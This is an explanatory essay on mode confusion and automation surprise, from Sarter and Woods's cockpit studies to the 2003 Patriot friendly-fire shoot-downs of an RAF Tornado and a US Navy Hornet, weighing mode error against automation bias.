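# Automation surprises and mode confusion in weapon and defense systems

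## Mode error, mode awareness and automation surprise in the cockpit

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Many of these surprises involve a mode, which is a setting that determines what the system does by itself and how it responds to a given input. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "mode confusion" when operators lose track of which mode is active or can no longer tell what the system will do next.

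Many air-defence systems have one mode in which a person fires, another in which the machine prepares the shot and a person approves it, and a third in which the machine fires unless somebody stops it. A crew that is mistaken about the current mode may let the system fire on a friendly aircraft, or wait for a shot that never comes. The vocabulary for analysing such mistakes comes largely from studies of airline pilots, whom researchers could question in large numbers and test in simulators. Sarter and Woods (1993) set out much of this vocabulary in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA that followed a series of studies at Ohio State University.

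### From word processors to autopilots

The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors in the 1980s, when the typical example was a word processor. If an editor's keys insert text in one mode and carry out commands in another, a writer who wrongly believes the inserting mode is active may type a word and delete a paragraph. The keystrokes were right for the mode the writer had in mind. Norman joked that a designer who wanted more errors should change the rules from one mode to the next. Sarter and Woods concluded from this that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. They therefore treated it as a breakdown of person and machine together.

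Mistakes with simple devices are often easy to catch. With a text editor, nothing can go wrong until the user does something, and the result usually appears at once. Early cockpit automation was similar in some ways. It had few modes, one overall setting for each function, and one fixed place on the panel for the name of the active mode. Pilots tended to notice a wrong setting quickly.

Pilots can program the Flight Management System, the computer at the centre of a modern cockpit, to fly the aircraft from takeoff through landing. It offers at least five ways to change altitude. Thrust, pitch and roll each have their own modes, which interact, and the mode indications are spread across several displays. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, the journal version of their argument, Sarter and Woods (1995) wrote that this flexibility demands more of pilots, who have to know more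 about each option and keep track of which is active.

Automation changes the pilot's job from flying by hand to supervisory control, in which a person sets up, monitors and corrects an automated process. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, the NASA researcher Barshi (2024) compares three positions. A driver with a manual gearbox in city traffic is in the loop, and someone asleep while a timer runs the coffee maker is out of the loop. A supervisor is on the loop, with nothing to do while the automation works but obliged to step in when it fails. Barshi regards this last position as the difficult one, because the supervisor can't tell when to step in if the machine shows no sign of trouble.

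Modes can also change without the pilot choosing them. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) uses an older classification of mode transitions. Some transitions happen as soon as the pilot presses a button. Others happen after the pilot arms a mode, which becomes active only when the aircraft meets a condition, such as crossing the radio beam that marks the glide path to the runway. A third kind happens without the pilot's direct involvement, often to keep the aircraft within safe limits. An indirect mode change is any change the operator did not explicitly select, whether the situation, the system or a side effect of another input caused it.

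An event as ordinary as an unforecast tailwind during descent can make the automation change modes. In one vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows a descent path that the computer calculated from the expected wind. If the tailwind is stronger than expected, the aircraft gains speed as it holds that path. When the automation can no longer stay within 150 feet of the path without further acceleration, it switches to a second mode, which holds speed instead of the path. The pilots then have to bring the aircraft back to its proper height, usually late in the flight, when they have plenty of other work.

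Sarter and Woods extended Norman's idea to machines that can act for long periods and change mode by themselves, where doing nothing can also be a mistake. With the word processor, a false belief about the mode could cause damage only through a wrong action, an error of commission, but a pilot who wrongly believes that the autopilot will level off the aircraft, and does not intervene, makes an error of omission. A mode error in this wider sense is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active but is wrong in the actual one. Barshi gives the example of the Korean airliner that strayed from its route and was shot down by Soviet forces in 1983. In his view, the loss was probably due in part to the pilots' failure to recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in a mode that held a heading and had never switched to the one that followed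 the programmed route.

Mode awareness, the ability to guard against such errors, therefore has to cover the future as well as the present. The operator must know which mode is active and what will end it. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, liked to say that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, how the pilots had ever got into that mode, and took their title from it.

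### Bangalore, 1990

Their main accident case was the crash of an Indian Airbus A320 on its approach to Bangalore in 1990. The pilot had put the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT mode without realising it. In that mode the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. With the engines at idle, an aircraft can hold its speed only by descending. This one descended too fast and hit the ground short of the runway.

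Sarter and Woods listed three ways a pilot can enter OPEN DESCENT. The first is to select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. The second is to pull the speed knob while EXPEDITE mode is active. The third is only to select a lower altitude during the altitude acquisition phase, which begins within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, as the autopilot prepares to level off. This third way contributed to the crash. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target, and this triggered OPEN DESCENT. Before the acquisition phase, the same selection would not have changed the mode.

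Here Norman's change of rules depended on the aircraft's height relative to an altitude that someone had entered earlier. To predict what the knob would do, the pilot would have had to know the rule and notice that the aircraft had just crossed the 200-foot threshold. Sarter and Woods thought it likely that a pilot who expected no mode change would not have watched the mode indications closely, and so would have missed the transition. The crew realized what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

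Sarter and Woods inferred the pilot's belief from his actions. They relied on a trade-press account of the investigation and wrote that he "must not have been aware" of the 200-foot condition. The mechanism is more certain because anyone can check an aircraft type's mode logic, which is much easier than establishing what a pilot was thinking in the last minute of a flight.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

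A simulator partly avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter knows the mode and can ask the pilot about it. Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. Each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed-base trainer, while an instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer behind them recorded what they did and introduced failures.

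The researchers built probes into the flight. Some were routine tasks, such as a change of route or a holding pattern. Others tested whether pilots understood how the automation worked, for instance what would happen if they lost the autothrottle, which sets engine power, in a descent. The probes of mode awareness were trickier. In one, the instructor pulled on the control yoke during a climb, which changed the active pitch mode, and the pilot had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. In another, the instructor set a pointer on the engine display to a false thrust value and asked which of two numbers the autothrottle would use.

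Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with most of the routine tasks, but the unusual tasks went badly. Just before takeoff, the instructor asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to takeoff power, so it will push the throttle levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot also disconnects it. At 64 knots it releases the levers, and the pilot can then move them freely. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

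The researchers judged that 65% of the pilots were unaware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Another 15% could describe its modes and activity during the takeoff when questioned but had not used that knowledge in their answer. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed. Four pilots, or 20%, gave the fully correct response, though one of them disconnected the autothrottle because he thought it was standard procedure, without knowing what would happen if he left it connected.

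However, the pilots in the experiment only described how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, although Sarter and Woods later wrote that they had failed to disengage the autothrottle. In a real abort, some might have felt the levers move forward under their hands and reacted. Two said they would hold the levers back, just in case. The result is good evidence of what pilots knew and could recall, but weaker evidence of what they would have done on a runway.

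Other probes tested behaviour more directly. When the glide path signal failed on the approach, its indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at that display. Eight of the 20 tried to start an automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without then engaging a mode that would fly to it. Sarter and Woods compared this to giving a new altitude to a colleague, who would take it as a request to go there.

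The pilots also had trouble anticipating mode changes. Only five knew at what height the mode for breaking off a landing would become available, and only one could predict the whole sequence of mode indications during the takeoff roll. Some were surprised by their own answers, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Wrong models and opaque displays

From these results and their earlier collection of incidents, Sarter and Woods identified two sources of trouble: the operator's wrong or incomplete mental model of how the automation behaves, and an opaque display. The cockpit showed mode names and target values, but the pilot had to gather them from several places and work out what they implied about the next few minutes. On a current airliner, one window showed descent targets as either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and 2,500 feet per minute looked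 almost the same there as 2.5 degrees, although the two are hard to confuse when spoken aloud.

Poor feedback and a wrong understanding of the automation make each other worse. Pilots who get little feedback have few chances to discover that they misunderstand the automation, and because they misunderstand it, they don't know which indication to watch. Even experienced pilots can go for years without correcting a misunderstanding, because they stick to a few familiar methods and awkward situations seldom arise. Sarter and Woods therefore looked to fewer modes, different training and better displays as remedies.

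They criticized designers, rather than pilots or automation as such, for adding to what pilots had to know and monitor without helping them do it. This makes the theory attractive for studying accidents, where operator error is the easy finding. But it does not show how common the problem is outside a simulator session that researchers designed to provoke it.

### How often automation surprises pilots

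In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot experiences about three automation surprises per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, and they estimated that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more frequent among less experienced pilots, with more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. They concluded that complex systems and interfaces were more responsible for the surprises than cognitive errors were.

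Albano and colleagues put similar questions to 145 Brazilian pilots in 2021, who reported an average of 2.01 (±0.40) mode confusions a year. A third reported none in the previous year. More experienced pilots were again more likely to report none, at 53% of those with more than 12,000 flight hours and 12% of those with fewer than 4,000. Pilots found the vertical navigation modes the most confusing, and 81 respondents said that their last episode had not affected the flight. The pilots were volunteers, recruited largely through an airline's staff association. About four in five flew the Boeing 737, so the survey is a poor guide to differences between manufacturers.

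The two averages are similar but measure different things. A pilot may know which mode is active and still be surprised by a failed sensor. Both surveys also omit any confusion the pilot never discovered, and they rely on pilots' memory for the rest.

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) found 234 accounts of automation doing something the crew had not expected among reports that airline crews had filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. Such reports cannot yield a rate, since nobody knows how many events went unreported, but they do show how the events unfolded. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Trippe and Mauro classified only about 4% as unexpected mode changes, but this probably understates how often mode changes were involved. They sorted events by what had surprised the crew,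 so a pilot who first learned of a mode change from an altitude deviation presumably appears among the altitude cases.

Pilots were the first to detect the problem in 78% of cases, but air traffic controllers spotted 63% of course deviations before the crew did. Of the 213 events that Trippe and Mauro could trace to a beginning, 66% involved a mistake by the pilots in operating the automation. In about half of those, the pilots had been trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. The airline evidence as a whole suggests that the problem is frequent but usually harmless, because there is time to notice and correct it. How far this applies to a weapon depends on the time between a wrong setting and a missile launch.

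### Whether "loss of awareness" explains an accident

Accident reports often say that a crew lost situation awareness, but the phrase may add little to the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised explanations of this kind, with "complacency" as their main example. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Such an explanation of a crash is circular, because the investigator infers from the crash that the crew had lost awareness and then cites that loss as the cause. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, made a broader criticism of accident models built on the internal failings of operators and organisations. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of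 human factors*, still object to treating people as components of a work system.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and operators' own ratings. They also held that awareness is distinct from performance, since an operator may understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. If the two can differ in this way, then "the crew was unaware" is a claim that could be false, and the reasoning is not circular.

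Sarter and Woods agree with the critics more than their vocabulary suggests. In 1993 they had already written that situation awareness was "just a label" for several mental activities, such as controlling attention and keeping track of influences on a process, and that searching for an agreed definition would probably not help. They were also wary of the usual measurements, because operators who rate their own awareness may not know what they missed, and freezing a simulator to question the pilot shows the pilot what is relevant. Their own method, a probe hidden in the task, assumes that awareness shows in performance, so they questioned the pilots afterwards.

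In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) later used the Dutch survey to try to settle part of the argument. They compared two models. The first, by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes surprises to complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when the operator knows which mode is active. In the second, pilots keep fitting what they see to what they expect until the mismatch becomes too large. On de Boer and Dekker's reading, the first model predicts that a surprise will reduce trust, that an alarm or a colleague will reveal the problem, and that pilots will cite too much trust and a lack of awareness as causes. The survey answers went against these predictions. Of 180 pilots who reported a surprise, 59% said that their trust had not changed, and 89% of those who answered the question about discovery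 had noticed the problem themselves. Of the 315 reasons the pilots gave for these events, 38 were too much trust and 25 were lack of situation awareness.

This test is weaker than it looks, and one of its authors was a party to the dispute. Pilots can report only the surprises they know about, which biases the results toward self-discovery. No Dutch pilot said that air traffic control had discovered the problem, whereas in Trippe and Mauro's reports controllers noticed it before the crew, or at the same moment, in 20% of cases. Questionnaires of this sort also mostly record how pilots prefer to describe such events. The Dutch pilots attributed 63% of the events to a system malfunction, the most frequent cause in their answers. De Boer and Dekker reinterpreted this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that aircraft systems seldom fail. In the Brazilian survey, a lack of situation or mode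 awareness tied with high workload as the most cited cause.

The charge of circularity is a weak objection to the simulator study, because the evidence of what pilots knew came from their answers, not from a crash. It is a serious objection to an accident inquiry in which investigators know only the outcome. "Loss of mode awareness" helps explain an accident if the investigator can say which mode was active, which mode the crew thought was active, and on what evidence. Without those details, Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the phrase merely redescribes the accident.

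### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic engagement

Applying the same reasoning to weapons requires a few military terms. An air-defence system keeps a record, called a track, of each object it detects, with a number, a position, a motion and an assigned identity. The identity can come from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. An engagement is the process that leads from a track to a shot. Friendly fire, which many US reports call "fratricide", is a shot at one's own or allied forces.

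In a manual mode, a person chooses the target and gives the command to fire, though the machine may have found the target and may aim the weapon. In a semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement but fires only when a person authorises it. In an automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. These are general definitions. Manufacturers and armed forces use the terms differently, and the terms don't fully describe what the person and the system each control.

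In semi-automatic mode, a weapon system holds fire if the crew does nothing, whereas in automatic mode it can fire without further action from them. Operators who think the system is in semi-automatic mode when it is in automatic can therefore commit a mode error by sitting still and studying the screen. This is Sarter and Woods's error of omission, and in this setting it can lead to a missile launch. The opposite confusion leaves a ship or battery undefended while its crew waits for the system to fire.

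Many accidents with automated weapons have nothing to do with modes. A crew may know which setting is active but approve a shot at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile. That suggests automation bias, or a false identification that no reasonable check would have caught. Telling mode error, automation bias and false identification apart requires separate evidence on three questions in every case. The first is what state the system was actually in, according to its recorded data, its design or later tests. The second is what state the crew believed it was in, according to what they said or did at the time rather than what an investigator supposes they must have thought. The third is what the display showed at that moment, in the form in which the crew had to read it.

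## Patriot and the RAF Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and its track seemed to lead straight to the battery. Patriot has a mode in which it can fire without a human command, so mode confusion is an obvious possible cause.

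### How a battery finds and engages a target

Patriot is a mobile air-defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. The U.S. Army meant it for aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. According to the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, which is the only part of the battery staffed during a battle. There, an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs the communications. A battalion normally has six batteries. Its control centre coordinates them and connects them with other forces.

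The radar steers its beam electronically, without rotating its antenna. When it detects an object, the system starts a track, then classifies and identifies it. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification establishes whose it is, partly through IFF, and gives the track a label such as "true friend", "unknown" or "hostile". The Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* explains that the battery may engage a track it has identified as hostile. The computer sends a launch command to a launcher, the radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer guides it to the target.

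Patriot has separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. A battery could presumably label tracks automatically while leaving every decision to fire to a person, so calling a battery "automatic" is ambiguous without naming the function.

### An automatic mode from another weapon

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operators choose the targets and authorise the shots. In automatic mode, they mainly monitor the system and can override it. The unit's standing procedures determine which mode they select. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile after launch.

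Hawley (2017) argued in *Patriot Wars* that the two modes have different origins. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He regarded the semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous system of this kind, because the computer helped more but a person still made each engagement decision. The automatic mode was a much bigger step. One of the prime contractor's systems engineers told him that the company had adapted the mode's engagement logic from Safeguard.

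In the 1970s, the Army briefly deployed Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic-missile system, to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, the system operated largely automatically. Hawley thought this reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk and few friendly objects would be in the way. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace that also contains friendly aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely.

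Hawley's main complaint was that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", his term for places where operators could influence the engagement logic as it ran. Operators could watch the process and stop it, but could do little to steer it. His account of the mode's origins rests on one engineer's remark, but his complaint about its design draws on his own studies of the system during development. Those studies had suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

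When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to handle each engagement manually. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode as "trading control" to the computer. It reports that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode in both Gulf wars, with operators monitoring. Anecdotal reports from 1991 described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came to trust the mode. Hawley warned against relying on it in an unpublished 1992 paper.

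### The loss of ZG710

The main public account of the shoot-down is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from British and American personnel.

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from a mission over Iraq. At 17,938 feet, its pilot had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base, following the published speeds and heights. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. The track did not respond to an IFF query. It met all the classification criteria, and the crew launched a missile in self-defence.

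The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them, so the label on the screen was wrong even though the software had applied its criteria correctly. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times during the flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power supply failure, and that the navigator had not switched it off.

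Some failures of this kind might not have produced a warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The Tornado's crew appear to have wrongly believed that their IFF was working, because nothing on their display indicated otherwise. The case combines a hidden change with poor feedback, as in the airliners Sarter and Woods described, although it was not a mode error because nobody had mistaken one setting for another. The RAF's Commander-in-Chief of Strike Command later recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's replies after takeoff.

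All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's system. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. Whether the codes would have helped depends on the fault in the Tornado, because a power failure that disabled its whole IFF set would also have blocked a Mode 1 reply.

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. They therefore couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which the Board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

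The crew complied with the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may fire, which allowed the battery to defend itself against an anti-radiation missile. The Board objected that these rules did not prevent a misclassified friendly aircraft from becoming a legitimate target. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement of May 2004 that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules.

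The Board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's next turn or change of height would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The Board put the time available for the decision at roughly a minute. This is the best figure because it comes from an inquiry with access to the evidence. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a compatible estimate of 10 to 60 seconds for verifying a launch and identifying the target. He also gave three to four minutes as the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud ballistic missile, but a missile's whole flight lasts longer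 than the time a crew has to decide, and the object in this case was an aircraft.

### Which mode the battery was in

The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "were operating autonomously", meaning that the battery was working without its normal connection to headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The phrase appears in a paragraph about the missing communications equipment and the radio relay. Hawley and colleagues used the word in the same way when they called early air-defence engagements "largely an autonomous process". People did nearly everything by hand in those engagements, with little coordination between units. Elsewhere Hawley used "near-autonomous" for systems that need little human control, so the word has two meanings in the literature on Patriot.

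FlightGlobal's news story on the inquiry (2004) changed the phrase to "autonomous mode". The story connected the term with the communications equipment, but the word "mode" suggests a switch on the console. A battery without a headquarters link could be in either engagement mode.

The Ministry of Defence summary does not name the engagement mode. It says the crew "launched the missile", had a minute to decide and could have delayed firing, which suggests that a person fired and fits semi-automatic mode best. But a crew in automatic mode also decide whether to stop the shot, and a short public summary might describe that decision in the same words.

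Most of the evidence that the battery was in automatic mode concerns how the Army used Patriot throughout the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". Hawley reports that after the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby so that they could stay in automatic mode without firing immediately, which implies that the mode was already in general use. Bertuccelli wrote that the shoot-downs were "believed to be" in automatic mode, but did not say who believed this.

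General practice doesn't establish how this battery was set, or how it was set for this kind of target. In his account of a later incident, Hawley refers to batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. If so, a battery might have been set to fire automatically at a ballistic missile but still have needed a person to authorise a shot at an anti-radiation missile. The mode remains unproven, but on balance the British account points to a deliberate launch by the crew. It deserves more weight than the others because it deals with this engagement and draws on witness statements.

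### Automation and trust

The Defense Science Board's task force examined Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The task force also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly fire incidents: Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions.

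That operating philosophy assumed heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have no time to question each track, so the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a large share of even a very reliable classifier's alarms can be false. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Crews' successes against real missiles gave them good reason to trust the system but could not have shown them this problem.

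The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Its finding applies to Patriot operations in general. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe what the crew that shot down ZG710 saw on their consoles or what they thought the system would do.

### Mode confusion or automation bias

If mode confusion caused the launch, the crew probably thought the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the missile launched while they were still studying the track. If automation bias caused it, they knew the mode but believed the label "anti-radiation missile" too readily.

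The uncertainty about the mode has limited bearing on this choice. The crew authorised the shot if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, or let it go ahead if the battery was in automatic mode and they knew it, and in either case they did so because they believed the label. Mode confusion explains the launch only if they were wrong about the mode, and no published account reports that they were or describes the launch as a surprise. The Board traced the shot to a false classification, and Hawley wrote that the crews in both of the war's fatal Patriot shoot-downs did what the Army had trained them to do.

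The evidence therefore favours automation bias over mode confusion, although the crew's statements, which would be the best test, are not public. Hawley made this diagnosis explicitly in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an earlier Army report on its programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The Army had not fully corrected the problem or told crews about it in training, and crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's own board of inquiry complained of "rote drills" in place of judgement, and Hawley added that units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

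This is good evidence that the Army encouraged uncritical trust, but less direct evidence about the two people at the consoles. Hawley's team studied the inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train, but chose not to retrace the operators' actions step by step. He had also been warning about automatic mode since 1992, so the shoot-downs confirmed a view he already held. Like "loss of awareness", "automation bias" can be a circular explanation if the only evidence for it is that the crew fired at the wrong target.

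The term also implies that a better check was available. The crew's IFF query had brought no reply, and they had no Mode 1 codes, an indirect link to headquarters and about a minute to act. They might have called the neighbouring battery, though nobody has shown that an answer would have come in time. They could have waited, and the Board believed that this would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the label had been right, waiting might have got them killed. Hawley himself cautioned against blaming the operators too much and traced the problem to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. The bias is therefore easier to show in the doctrine than in the crew.

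The crew probably misjudged how far they could rely on the automation's classifications. In Sarter and Woods's terms, this is a faulty mental model, but not a mistake about the mode. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) treated these as separate problems in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had a median score of 8, insufficient mode awareness 4 and automation bias 2. These rankings are opinions given many years after the Tornado's loss. The researchers noticed that the soldiers who knew the system best seemed more worried about automation bias than the others, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

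After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching operators how to query a track's classification. According to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen training by much. Crews in later tests of Patriot software still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected.

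## Patriot and the US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Tornado's crew probably died because soldiers believed a false label and chose to fire. In Hawley's account, however, the Hornet was shot down because the person directing the engagement gave an order that was meant only to prepare the launchers but caused them to fire.

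### A safeguard improvised after the Tornado

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders still needed automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but in that mode the system could fire at a track it had misclassified. According to Hawley, units stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers in standby. The system could then detect a missile and prepare to engage it, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at a track before the system engaged it.

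Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives a different account. In it, he wrote that standby became standard practice in some Patriot units after the friendly-fire "incidents". Taken literally, the plural includes the Hornet's loss, so the practice began after it. In that case there may have been no launchers in standby on 2 April, which would make his later explanation wrong.

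Press reports from 2003 don't settle the date. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported that US Central Command had been considering "procedural changes" after the Tornado shootdown and a second incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. But *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), a memorial page for the pilot, reprints a May 2003 news story in which critics asked why the Army had not changed Patriot's firing rules after the Tornado shootdown. Units could have adopted standby locally without changing those rules. The 2017 account is probably right, because it is more detailed and because an order to bring launchers to ready makes sense only if they were not ready already, but the dating still depends on Hawley's word.

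### From a false track to a launch

White's aircraft was one of two Hornets returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Patriot batteries near Karbala were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it fought its way towards Baghdad. Patriot reported a ballistic missile, but Hawley writes that there was none. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

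In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested how this could happen. A battery works out where an object is from the echoes of its own radar beam. If several batteries operate close together, one may pick up another's signals and calculate the position of an object that does not exist. The system may then associate this false target with a real aircraft nearby. John Pike, the director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close to one another. Postol offered interference as a partial explanation for both shoot-downs. The RAF inquiry gave a different cause for the Tornado shoot-down, but Hawley's account supports Postol's explanation for the Hornet.

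The battalion's tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement at the battalion control centre, responded to the track by ordering, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to be prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system had classified the track as one, so it engaged once the first launcher was ready.

The false track alone need not have killed anyone, because a missile fired at empty sky usually hits nothing. But these missiles were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by colliding with it. As a PAC-3 nears the target's expected position, it uses its own seeker to find the object it should hit. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and detected the Hornet instead.

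This fits Postol's observation that two of the missiles fired at friendly aircraft made large course corrections in flight. He took the corrections as evidence of a fault in the homing system, which should have searched only a limited area. Hawley wrote that the aircraft was in the wrong place at the wrong time.

IFF may have offered no protection either. According to the May 2003 news story, Patriot was not designed to check for an IFF signal from a target it had identified as a missile, because missiles carry no transponder. Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed that he saw two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

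### One order with two effects

The effect of the order depended on the engagement mode, the status of the launchers, and whether the system had a hostile missile track. Each of these had two possible values, which gives eight states. The table below simplifies Hawley's account and does not reproduce Patriot's software. For example, it leaves out cases where a battery has different settings for different kinds of target, or where only some of its launchers are in standby.

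| Engagement mode | Hostile missile track | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready, after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Absent | Cannot fire | Prepared to fire, but has no target |
| Semi-automatic | Present | Cannot fire | Prepared to fire, but waits for a person to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | Absent | Cannot fire | Prepared to fire, and will engage the next hostile missile track unless a person stops it |
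| Automatic | Present | Cannot fire | Fires unless a person stops it |

When there is a hostile track, the order prepares a battery in semi-automatic mode to fire, but it makes a battery in automatic mode fire. To know which effect it would have, the tactical director needed to know all three conditions. Judging by what Hawley says he intended, he seems to have had a simpler table in mind, with only one:

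| Launchers | What the battery does |
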